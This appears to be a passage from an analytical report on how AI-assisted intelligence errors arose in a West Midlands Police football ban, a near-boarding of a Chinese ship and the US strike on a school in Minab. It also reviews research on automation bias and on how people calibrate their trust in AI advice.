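Guildford retired in January. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) announced in August that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026) reports that Guildford could face a charge of gross misconduct. The investigation does not in itself establish that any of the five did anything wrong.

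Cooke's former inspectorate finished its wider inquiry in September and called for a government review of safety arrangements at public events, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The Home Affairs Committee had already recommended more attention to detail within the force, and asked the government to consider whether advisory groups needed more guidance on challenging evidence. None of the committee's recommendations deals specifically with AI tools. This is partly reasonable, because better intelligence procedures would have caught the human errors too. But it leaves open how a chief constable who believes his force doesn't use AI would find out that someone had used it.

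### The report on the Chinese ship

Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen reported the second case for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It happened that spring, during the American war with Iran. The war had begun over the US vow to keep Iran from having nuclear weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

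Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases. It wrongly identified the material on board as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

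The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and cancelled the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war.

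### What is still unknown about the ship

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. Neither Ynetnews nor AFP explains what made officials look at the report again.

An ordinary public chatbot can't search secret American databases, so if the chatbot found the signals intelligence itself, it was probably a government system or a commercial model that the government had connected to classified data. Alternatively, the analyst may have pasted secret material into a public product, which would be a serious security breach. The difference may not matter much for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

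The kind of error is also uncertain. The chatbot may have misclassified a real material on the manifest as a weapons component, or it may have fabricated a nuclear connection that no input supported. Because CNN couldn't identify the cargo, readers have to take the source's word that the report was entirely false. If the ship was carrying industrial goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, the analyst may have stated a suspicion as fact rather than reported something with no basis.

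The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which oversees forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to AFP. Three senators have asked for investigations, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* says the material they released doesn't independently establish what happened. Their letter relies on the public report, so it doesn't confirm it.

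### How a standard format hides the source of a claim

An analyst who reads a chatbot's answer has some idea of how far to trust it. The analyst can see the question and whether the answer cited any sources, and can ask again to see if the answer changes. A commander who reads the finished report under the analyst's name usually can't do any of this.

Standard formats help busy readers find what they need. Until a few years ago, they were also weak evidence of care, because somebody had to read the sources before writing a competent report. With AI, an analyst can produce a report that looks just as competent without doing that reading, so readers who still judge a report by its form will trust it too much.

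Some invented numbers show why the change is hard to notice. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 reports in the same format:

- 900 that analysts wrote from the sources, 5 percent of them wrong: 45 errors
- 100 that analysts wrote from unchecked chatbot answers, 20 percent of them wrong: 20 errors

The overall error rate is 6.5 percent, compared with 5 percent if analysts had written every report from the sources. Few readers would notice such a small rise, but the chatbot reports make up a tenth of the total and contain almost a third of the errors. If the staff had time to check 100 reports and knew which ones came from a chatbot, they could find up to 20 errors. If that provenance had been lost, they would have to choose reports at random and would find six or seven.

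Combining sources can hide weak evidence too. A report that draws on both public records and intercepted messages seems to have two independent kinds of evidence that agree. In the ship case, a chatbot combined the two. If the intercepts contained no mention of nuclear material, and the chatbot merely connected them with the manifest, they added no support to the claim. To check this, a reader would need to see each source separately.

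As a claim is repeated, it gets further from its source, and the repetition can look like confirmation. In Birmingham, the silver commander's report repeated false statements from the gold commander's letter. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on that report. Senior officers also repeated inaccurate AI-generated claims to MPs.

Errors like these can occur without AI. The figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam began as somebody's assumption, and the police report stated it as fact. Chatbots make the problem worse because they can produce many specific claims quickly. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology also puts analysts under more pressure to publish fast. The one person who knows that a claim came from a chatbot may not check it. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which users spent less and less time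 scrutinising a chatbot's answers.

The format may have mattered less than the sender. The advisory group knew that its information came from the police, and might have believed the same claims in a plain email. The format is a better explanation in the ship case, because the report circulated widely and many of its readers probably didn't know the analyst. Neither case can separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by showing different groups of officers the same false claim as a chatbot answer, an email or a standard report, and counting how many in each group asked for the evidence. The West Point cadets deferred more to advisers described as well tested, which hints that presentation matters.

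### How strong the two records are

| | West Midlands Police | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 200 documents, 20 interviews, recordings of meetings and parliamentary testimony | One CNN story that cites four unnamed people |
| The false document | Inspectors and MPs read it, and Cooke quotes it | Not public |
| The tool | Microsoft Copilot | Unknown |
| The truth | No such match took place | Cargo unknown |
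| Official admission | The chief constable's letter | None when the story appeared |
| Important gaps | The Copilot queries, and the notes of the Dutch call | The chatbot's inputs and answer, and the reason for the late check |

The police record has weaknesses. Cooke described his views as preliminary, and the committee based its most important finding about Amsterdam on evidence it kept confidential. But the central facts don't depend on trusting either, because anyone can confirm that Maccabi did not play West Ham, and Guildford admitted the cause against his own interest.

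Many outlets have carried the ship story, but Ynetnews, AFP and Hindustan Times all relay CNN, so they add no independent evidence. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says that the United States nearly attacked the ship, while CNN's sources described a plan to board it. A boarding could have turned violent, but it is not the same as an attack.

The account is more credible because it comes from four sources and gives a specific sequence of events that the Pentagon could have denied. But the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate, for instance if they opposed the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI quickly. It's reasonable to believe that a false AI-assisted report circulated and that the military prepared to act on it. The claim that it almost started a war is much less certain, because it is one person's judgement about what China would have done.

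### Whether the late check shows that human review works

According to CNN, people looked at the evidence, found the error and cancelled the boarding before anyone reached the ship. A fully automatic system that sent forces based on reports alone would have gone ahead. Like Petrov's decision in 1983, the cancellation counts as a correct rejection.

The check came very late, though. The analyst had the intelligence about the manifest and was in the best position to notice that it didn't support the chatbot's answer. Other people then read the report, planned the operation and sent up aircraft. Officials seem to have found the problem quickly once they looked closely, which suggests that an earlier check would have taken little effort. The delay was also dangerous, because a Chinese crew or navy might have reacted to approaching American aircraft before anyone could recall them.

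The number of people who handle a report can be a poor guide to how many checks it receives. Suppose an error has to get past four people, each with an independent 50 percent chance of noticing it. The chance that it gets through is:

0.5⁴ = 1/16, or about 6 percent

If the first three reviewers assume that somebody else has checked, and only the fourth looks, the chance rises to 50 percent, even though the procedure still has four human reviewers. A standard format encourages this because each reader takes the document as a sign that it has already been checked.

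Whether the late check reflects well on the military depends heavily on why it took place. If planners always examine the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the last safeguard worked as intended, and the main fault was that nobody had checked sooner. But if the check happened only because one officer had a doubt, the same operation might have gone ahead on another day. US officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. This makes luck more plausible, but planners could still have a general rule for checking all intelligence.

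Review worked less well in the police case. Senior officers, the advisory group and the elected commissioner all had a chance to question the false claims before the match, but the ban stayed in place. Outsiders exposed the errors only after the match, when the Sunday Times compared the police account with what Dutch officers said and MPs began asking questions. The military may have been more careful because boarding a Chinese ship is far more serious than excluding football fans, and because a commander has to give a final order.

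One caught error doesn't show how reliable the military's review is. A review that stops 99 percent of false reports or one that stops only 10 percent would occasionally produce a near miss like this. To tell them apart, investigators would need to sample the reports that led to action, trace each claim back to its original source, and count how many were false.

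## The Minab school strike and outdated target data

Tracing a claim back to its source exposes an error only if the source is correct. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. An American intelligence database still listed the site as a naval facility, so anyone who compared the target list with the database would have found that they matched.

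Before the strike, military staff had put the site through the Maven Smart System, and officials have since blamed the error partly on too much reliance on its AI. Nothing published so far indicates that the software created or altered the false entry. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so nearly all the detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

### The school and the casualty figures

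The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that online maps labelled the building as a school and that it had a website about its pupils and teachers.

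Counts of the dead differ. Straight Arrow News cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children. In June, Bloomberg put the total at nearly 200 in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In September, it put the total at more than 150. Its figure for children hardly changed, from an estimated 120 to at least 123.

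Human Rights Watch (2026) compared lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, and could match some of the names. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that all the figures came from sources close to the Iranian government. She also questioned reports of dead boys at a girls' school, but the school taught both boys and girls. Her complaint about the lack of an independent count was fair in March and is a reason to treat the highest totals with caution.

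### What the database held

The missiles hit where they were aimed. A Washington Post story from March, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN), published the same month, reported that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information. According to Human Rights Watch, that information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

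The military keeps its official target intelligence in MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and that people often update by hand. It holds lists of possible targets and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. The Pentagon plans to replace it with MARS, a more automated system, but MARS is years behind schedule and both are in use. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found MIDB "unable to meet current needs", according to Bloomberg's June report in the Los Angeles Times.

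According to the same report, an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official database, and nobody passed the note to commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but no one updated its database entry.

These later reviews are harder to explain than the lost remark. Bloomberg also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, after the fence, the painted walls and the football pitch had appeared, and they should have raised doubts unless they were too poor to show these features. A newer picture might not have helped unless someone had used it to check whether the label was still correct.

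Minab was probably not an isolated case. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some target data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2017, when relations with North Korea worsened, the United States began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical information took more than a year to update.

### What Maven did with the entry

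Palantir, an American software company, makes Maven, which combines more than 150 data inputs. According to Bloomberg's September report in the Los Angeles Times, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets. The site then became one of the recommended targets for the first day of the war.

In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well each one fit the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review.

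"Emerged" could mean that an algorithm ranked the site highly because the entry described a Guard naval facility, or that staff used Maven mostly to display and sort the list and then chose the site themselves. In either case, the recommendation followed from a false premise already in the data. A misclassification, such as image-recognition software labelling a current picture of the school as a barracks, would be a different failure, and no published account describes one.

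The officials said that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to believe things about the software that differ from the contract.

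Palantir and the officials could both be right. Software can meet its contract and still contribute to an accident if its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. If staff at Central Command did take the lack of an alert from Maven to mean that the entry was sound, they made an omission error, which the aircraft experiments with the public and the cadets couldn't test. The mistake is easy to make because a user who sees no alert can't tell whether the software checked the data and found no problem or never checked it.

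After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. According to one person familiar with the work, the functions have already caught some anomalies. So such an automated check was feasible, although nobody has shown that it would have caught the Minab entry.

Some summaries go further than the evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* opens by saying that a Pentagon investigation found the United States "relied heavily" on AI in preparing for the strike. Bloomberg's sources made a narrower claim about some personnel at one command, and they described the strike as the result of many small failures. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders can't tell how much weight the investigators gave AI compared with the old record, the staff cuts and the hurry.

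### What people decided

CNN's reporting puts more of the blame on commanders. Citing three sources, CNN reported in July that senior officers had set aside alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that the intelligence on some targets needed re-verification, as Aydogan (2026) summarises in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

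This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account, in which staff expected a flag that never came. The alerts may have appeared in the databases but not in Maven, which would fit with Straight Arrow News tracing the old intelligence to MIDB and MARS. Or senior commanders may have seen the alerts while the staff who prepared the list did not. If nobody saw a warning, the Pentagon could fix much of the problem by displaying it in the right place, but more warnings of the same kind would probably achieve little if commanders saw it and went ahead.

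As CNN's sources describe them, the alerts showed only that the intelligence was old, so a commander who read them would not have learned that the site was a school. If the same alert appeared beside hundreds of targets, it gave little information about any particular one. Commanders knew that the list contained old entries and that some of these could be wrong, and they could either accept that risk or delay the strikes.

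Analysts had little time to update the records. According to Bloomberg, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts had started with mobile and more threatening sites, but did not finish before the war began. This order made some sense, because a missile launcher's recorded location can be out of date within hours. But people can wrongly trust an old record of a building because the building never moves. In the Minab entry, the coordinates were still accurate and only the description had become false.

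Two further reviews might have helped. One is target vetting, an optional military process in which officials assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target and look at any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to omit it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, so it either did not vet the school or missed the error.

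The other was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these staff, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to the officials, the team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because leaders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never required, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

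### Where the inquiry stands

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In early March, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought so too but had not reached a final conclusion. On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command.

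The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the Senate only that a US bomb may have destroyed the school, according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald. In July, President Trump said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened, but he accepted that old intelligence might have been the cause. About two dozen Democratic senators have demanded the findings. By late September the investigation was nearly complete, but the Pentagon had not published it and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

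CNN's sources also complained about a missing review. After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence as the third stage of a damage assessment. As of early July, the military had not asked them to do so. A US official told Cohen that the outside investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the delay since April was due to failures that went back years. Using an outside investigation makes some sense, because the DIA supplied the data and would have been examining its own mistake. But Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the investigation's interviews, so others who were still choosing targets in Iran had less chance to learn from the error.

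In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the mission said that the American failure to do so "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding. It concerns the duty of the people who attacked, which a software fault would not remove.

The public evidence is better than for the Chinese ship, where every account depends on a single CNN story. Bloomberg and CNN each interviewed their own sources, and both report that the entry was out of date, that an analyst's remark stayed in a separate tool, and that Central Command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff. But the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, and officials involved in the targeting process have a motive to blame the software or the commanders.

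### Why ordinary checking misses a stale entry

An analyst can often catch a fabrication by checking the inputs, as with the invented meeting that appeared in none of the twelve intercepted messages. At Minab, an analyst who did the same would have found an official but outdated entry that supported the recommendation.

| | Fabrication | Stale-data error |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it begins** | In the model's output | In a record that was once true |
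| **Comparing the output with its inputs** | Finds no support for the claim | Appears to confirm the claim |
| **Using a model that invents less** | Makes the error rarer | Has no effect |
| **What exposes it** | The original sources | Newer evidence from somewhere else |

The software can therefore work as its designers intended and still recommend a school as a target. Having a second program or officer check the target would not help if they used the same database, and their agreement might make everyone more confident in the recommendation.

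Records also become less accurate without anyone making a new mistake. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the military buildings on a list become civilian each year. This rate is invented, since nobody has published a real one. If no one updates the list, the share of entries that are wrong after t years is:

1 − 0.995ᵗ

It is 0.5 percent after one year, or 5 entries in a list of 1,000, and 4.9 percent after ten years, or 49 entries. Testing the software on the day it was installed would not reveal this rise, because the software has not changed.

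The record of past strikes is little help in estimating the true rate of stale entries. Cooper told the Senate that the school was the only case of civilian casualties he was aware of in more than 13,600 strikes, but investigations by human rights groups and news organisations contradict him. Even an accurate count of casualties would miss some stale entries, because a missile that hits an empty clinic or warehouse may kill nobody.

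Speed makes the problem worse if people use it to shorten the whole process. Suppose it takes two hours to re-examine one entry. A team of 50 would then need five eight-hour days to re-examine 1,000 entries. If the software prepares the list in minutes and the strikes begin the next day, the team can re-examine only a fifth of them. In the slower process, staff spent some time with each target and might have noticed something odd.

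However, people had reviewed the Minab building several times in the years before the war, apparently without any great hurry, and had not corrected the label. Maven also saved staff hours that Central Command could in principle have spent checking old entries. The deadline and the number of targets probably did more harm than the software's speed, although commanders might not have attempted so many targets in a day without that speed.

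### Checks that could have caught it

The simplest check is to put a date beside each entry showing when someone last confirmed the site's purpose with new evidence. A "last reviewed" date would be less useful, since the one for the Minab site could have looked fairly recent because staff kept reviewing the building. The military could also keep any entry past a certain age off the strike list until someone confirms it again, instead of showing a warning that commanders can set aside.

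Analysts could re-examine only the older entries. If 300 of the 1,000 entries in the example were more than ten years old, checking those would take 600 hours, or 12 hours for each of the 50 analysts. The work could take much longer where analysts need new satellite images, as the long effort on North Korea suggests. Strikes on some legitimate targets would also have to wait, which is a serious problem if those targets can fire missiles in the meantime.

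Recent imagery would have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the playground. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 used no special software, as far as the reports indicate. But it is hard to have enough people to look at thousands of sites, and image-recognition software could help by comparing old and new pictures and picking out the sites that have changed.

Comparing the target list with public maps would have taken even less effort. Bloomberg's June report gives the example of an automated check against Google Maps that flags conflicts for a person to review, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project that month. Since Minab's school was labelled on online maps, such a check would have had a good chance of catching the error. It could also produce false alarms, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A conflict should therefore prompt an analyst to review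 the site rather than automatically remove it from the list.

No-strike lists may not catch outdated target data, because MIDB is the national database for both no-strike and target lists. If staff compile both from the same outdated record, the school will appear on the target list as a naval facility and be missing from the no-strike list, so comparing the two will reveal no conflict. The comparison works only if staff take the schools and hospitals on the no-strike list from a separate source, such as local maps or education records.

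Linking the analysts' tools to the target database would have made the 2019 remark appear beside the entry every time someone opened it. The link could still fail if everyone assumed that somebody else had dealt with the remark. To prevent that, the system could block the target until a named person had investigated the remark and recorded what they found.

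## How trust and checking change when AI systems err

Before the strike on the Minab school, some personnel at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. People base such expectations on what they hear about a tool and how it has performed. These expectations affect how closely they check its output. In one large experiment, people gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, yet did less work of their own when the system's confidence was high. Other research suggests that people check less carefully when a tool is usually right, so halving its errors may not halve the harm they cause. Most of this evidence comes from civilians, and little of it shows what people do after they notice a tool's mistake.

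### Less work and too little deference

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured both effects in an online fact-checking experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements from a collection based on Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. Beside each statement, participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80 percent of the statements rated 80 percent likely to be true were true. Participants could search the web before giving their own probability. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance at another $20, and they saw the right answer after every statement.

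Participants classified 73.5 percent of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have scored by copying the AI. But when the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, which is no help, they were right 62 percent of the time. When it gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow it.

A second group judged 40 statements each in September. In one part of the experiment, they saw only one of three probabilities. When the probability was 81 percent, they were right 78 percent of the time, but would have been right 81 percent of the time if they had always answered "true". When it was 24 percent, they were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if they had always answered "false".

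Participants also spent less time on a statement when the AI rated it very likely to be true. In the first group, they spent about 40 percent less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave the statement an even chance of being true. Part of that gap is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. The second group gives a fairer comparison, because its members saw the AI's probability for some statements and not for others. Seeing the probability cut their average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45. The time fell by about seven seconds when the probability was above 75 percent, but by only one second when it was between 25 and 75 percent.

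### How both can be true

How much evidence people gather is separate from how much weight they give it. Someone can spend only ten seconds on a search page because the AI sounds sure, yet trust what they read there more than the AI's answer.

Odds make this easier to see. Suppose the AI puts the odds that a statement is true at 4 to 1, and a quick search turns up evidence that favours "false" by 3 to 1. If the two sources are independent and there is no other information, the correct odds are 4 × 1/3, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of "true". People may give either source too much or too little weight, which a simple model expresses with two exponents:

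final odds = (AI's odds)ᵇ × (own odds)ᶜ

Both exponents should be 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated them at 0.8 and 1.6 for their participants. They also cite a 2023 study of professional radiologists, which estimated 0.26 and 0.87. Applied to the example, these weights give:

| | Weight on AI (b) | Weight on own evidence (c) | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 57% |
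| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 34% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 36% |

Both groups would wrongly overrule the AI, but for different reasons. The fact-checkers relied on the AI about as much as they should have but were overconfident in their own findings. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight underuse of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. The radiologists had about the right confidence in their own evidence but largely ignored the AI.

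This matters for training because a course on how reliable the software is might help people like the radiologists but would do little for the fact-checkers, who needed to learn how often they were wrong themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. Intelligence analysts, as professionals, may resemble the radiologists, but neither study included any analysts.

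Spending less time on confident predictions can be reasonable, because more searching would seldom change the answer. In this study, showing the AI's probability made participants' own evidence about 0.1 percentage points less accurate across all statements, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the loss was 2.7 points for statements to which the AI gave a probability below 25 percent. An analyst who has no search link and is under time pressure from a commander could lose much more accuracy.

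### Why a more accurate tool may get less checking

*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), reports that consistently accurate automation produces more automation-bias errors than automation of varying accuracy. A likely reason is that catching an error reminds users that checking is worthwhile, and after weeks without catching one, checking starts to feel like wasted effort.

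That finding compares steady accuracy with changing accuracy, which is not quite the same as comparing high with low. A tool that is consistently 95 percent accurate and one that alternates between 90 and 100 percent have the same average. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* offers more direct support, stating that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift.

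Researchers disagree about how much a heavy workload matters. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis that was hard to verify, and concluded that the mental effort a decision requires may matter more than the number of tasks. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected the number of automation bias errors. Few of the studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the size of these effects is uncertain. If difficulty of checking is the main cause, an intelligence officer with only one report to assess and no interruptions could still accept a false claim because the evidence is in another agency's files.

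Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

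All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that good start contributed. *Check the box!* cites research in which people who saw system errors during their initial training checked more later. This fits the Israeli officer B.'s account of how checks on Lavender lapsed.

The radiologists in this experiment followed a machine's advice too readily, while those in the 2023 study gave such advice too little weight. These results need not conflict, because the studies used different tasks and measures, and wrong advice was common in the mammogram experiment. The same person may also make both mistakes, giving a tool too little weight on average but still following it when its error is hard to see.

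### When halving the errors gives no gain

In the earlier illustration, a tool made 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and users accepted 18 percent of them. Suppose a developer halves the errors, and users come to trust the tool so much that they accept 40 percent of those that remain:

- before: 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 errors acted on
- after: 10 × 0.40 = 4.0 errors acted on

The improved tool does slightly more harm through false outputs. The 40 percent figure is hypothetical, not a prediction. With ten errors, the break-even point is 36 percent. Any smaller rise in acceptance leaves users better off, though by less than the developer might claim.

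Careless checking can undo only so much of an improvement in accuracy. If the developer cut the errors to three, users would act on fewer errors than before even if they accepted all three. Users who trust the tool more will also reject fewer of its correct outputs, which may be a large benefit. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced mistakes. The calculation is therefore no reason to prefer a less accurate tool, but a buyer who looks only at the error rate will overestimate the benefit of a more accurate one.

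Agarwal and colleagues predict instead that people would overrule a better tool too often. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access on 5,000 of their statements, and it classified 86.4 percent correctly. They predict that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would get only 83.0 percent right. This assumes that people respond to a stated probability of 90 percent in the same way whichever model it comes from. If people learned to defer more to the better model, their overall score could rise even as they caught fewer of its mistakes. Where a rare mistake could kill people, the number of mistakes caught may matter more than the overall score.

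### What people report after a fabrication

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked chatbot users how fabrications and other plausible falsehoods had affected their trust. Of those users, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a small loss and 31 percent a significant loss.

The figures come from an online survey conducted between December 2024 and January 2025, mostly of people in Germany and Switzerland. The researchers recruited 192 participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. Five had never used a language model and answered only a question about why they hadn't. The other 187 answered four multiple-choice and up to 11 open questions about their experience with ChatGPT, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. The researchers did not measure anyone's trust before and after an error.

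The 49 percent who reported no change may have had different reasons. Some may have had no error to react to, since only 68 percent of users said they had experienced a hallucination. Others had been sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose. Some of the 31 percent who reported less trust had not known about hallucinations and apparently lost trust when they saw the example in the survey. One of them wrote that every answer AI had ever given now made them feel insecure.

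About one user in nine described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One said they trusted the information fully if an error would be harmless, but only 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than distrust everything. That fits the answers, but the survey did not test whether people who said they were careful with important questions actually checked them. Ryser and colleagues also cite a KPMG and University of Melbourne study in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

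An error that nobody notices can't reduce trust. In the illustration above, users of the original tool catch about 16 of its 20 errors, so it appears to them to be wrong 1.6 percent of the time. If they stopped checking, they would see no errors. Participants in the fact-checking experiment learned the right answer within seconds, but the chief constable of West Midlands Police took 11 weeks to learn the source of the invented match.

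People can miss errors in fluent text even when their job is to look for them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators to judge answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers because they were well written. Fluent text plausibly causes more automation bias than a bare recommendation, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

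### What makes American officers trust military AI

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for the highest ranks, in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army used in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, how much control people had, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

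Average trust was 0.70 at the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust about 0.31 lower in the scenarios with the most deaths than in those with the fewest. The officers thus seem to have cared about the consequences of using the technology as well as how often it was right. An error that kills people may reduce trust in a tool far more than the same error in a test.

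The experiment shows which descriptions make officers say they would trust AI. None of the officers used a tool or saw one fail, so it can't show how quickly they would stop trusting AI after a false identification. Lushenko cites earlier research in which users' trust started high and fell as they encountered errors. The article is about AI that advises leaders on strategy, but the scenarios describe battlefield technology, so they are weaker evidence about trust in strategic advice from AI.

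The officer sample was small, with nearly 100 usable responses, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the survey. Lushenko called it a convenience sample, not representative of the military. He also surveyed nearly 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The cadets were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission.

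### Stated trust and behaviour

Those cadets might still reject a tool's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues compared a different group, the West Point cadets, with the public. Adjusting for trust in AI and other traits barely changed the gap between the two groups in following wrong advice. People's general statements about AI may be a poor guide to how they respond to a particular output.

Orders and deadlines can further separate trust from checking. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve AI they don't trust. Officers' approvals under orders, as with Lavender, reveal little about their trust. An army that wants to know whether its people check a tool should measure the time they spend, the sources they open and the errors they catch, most of which a questionnaire about trust would miss.

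The behavioural evidence from armed forces is thinner than the evidence on attitudes:

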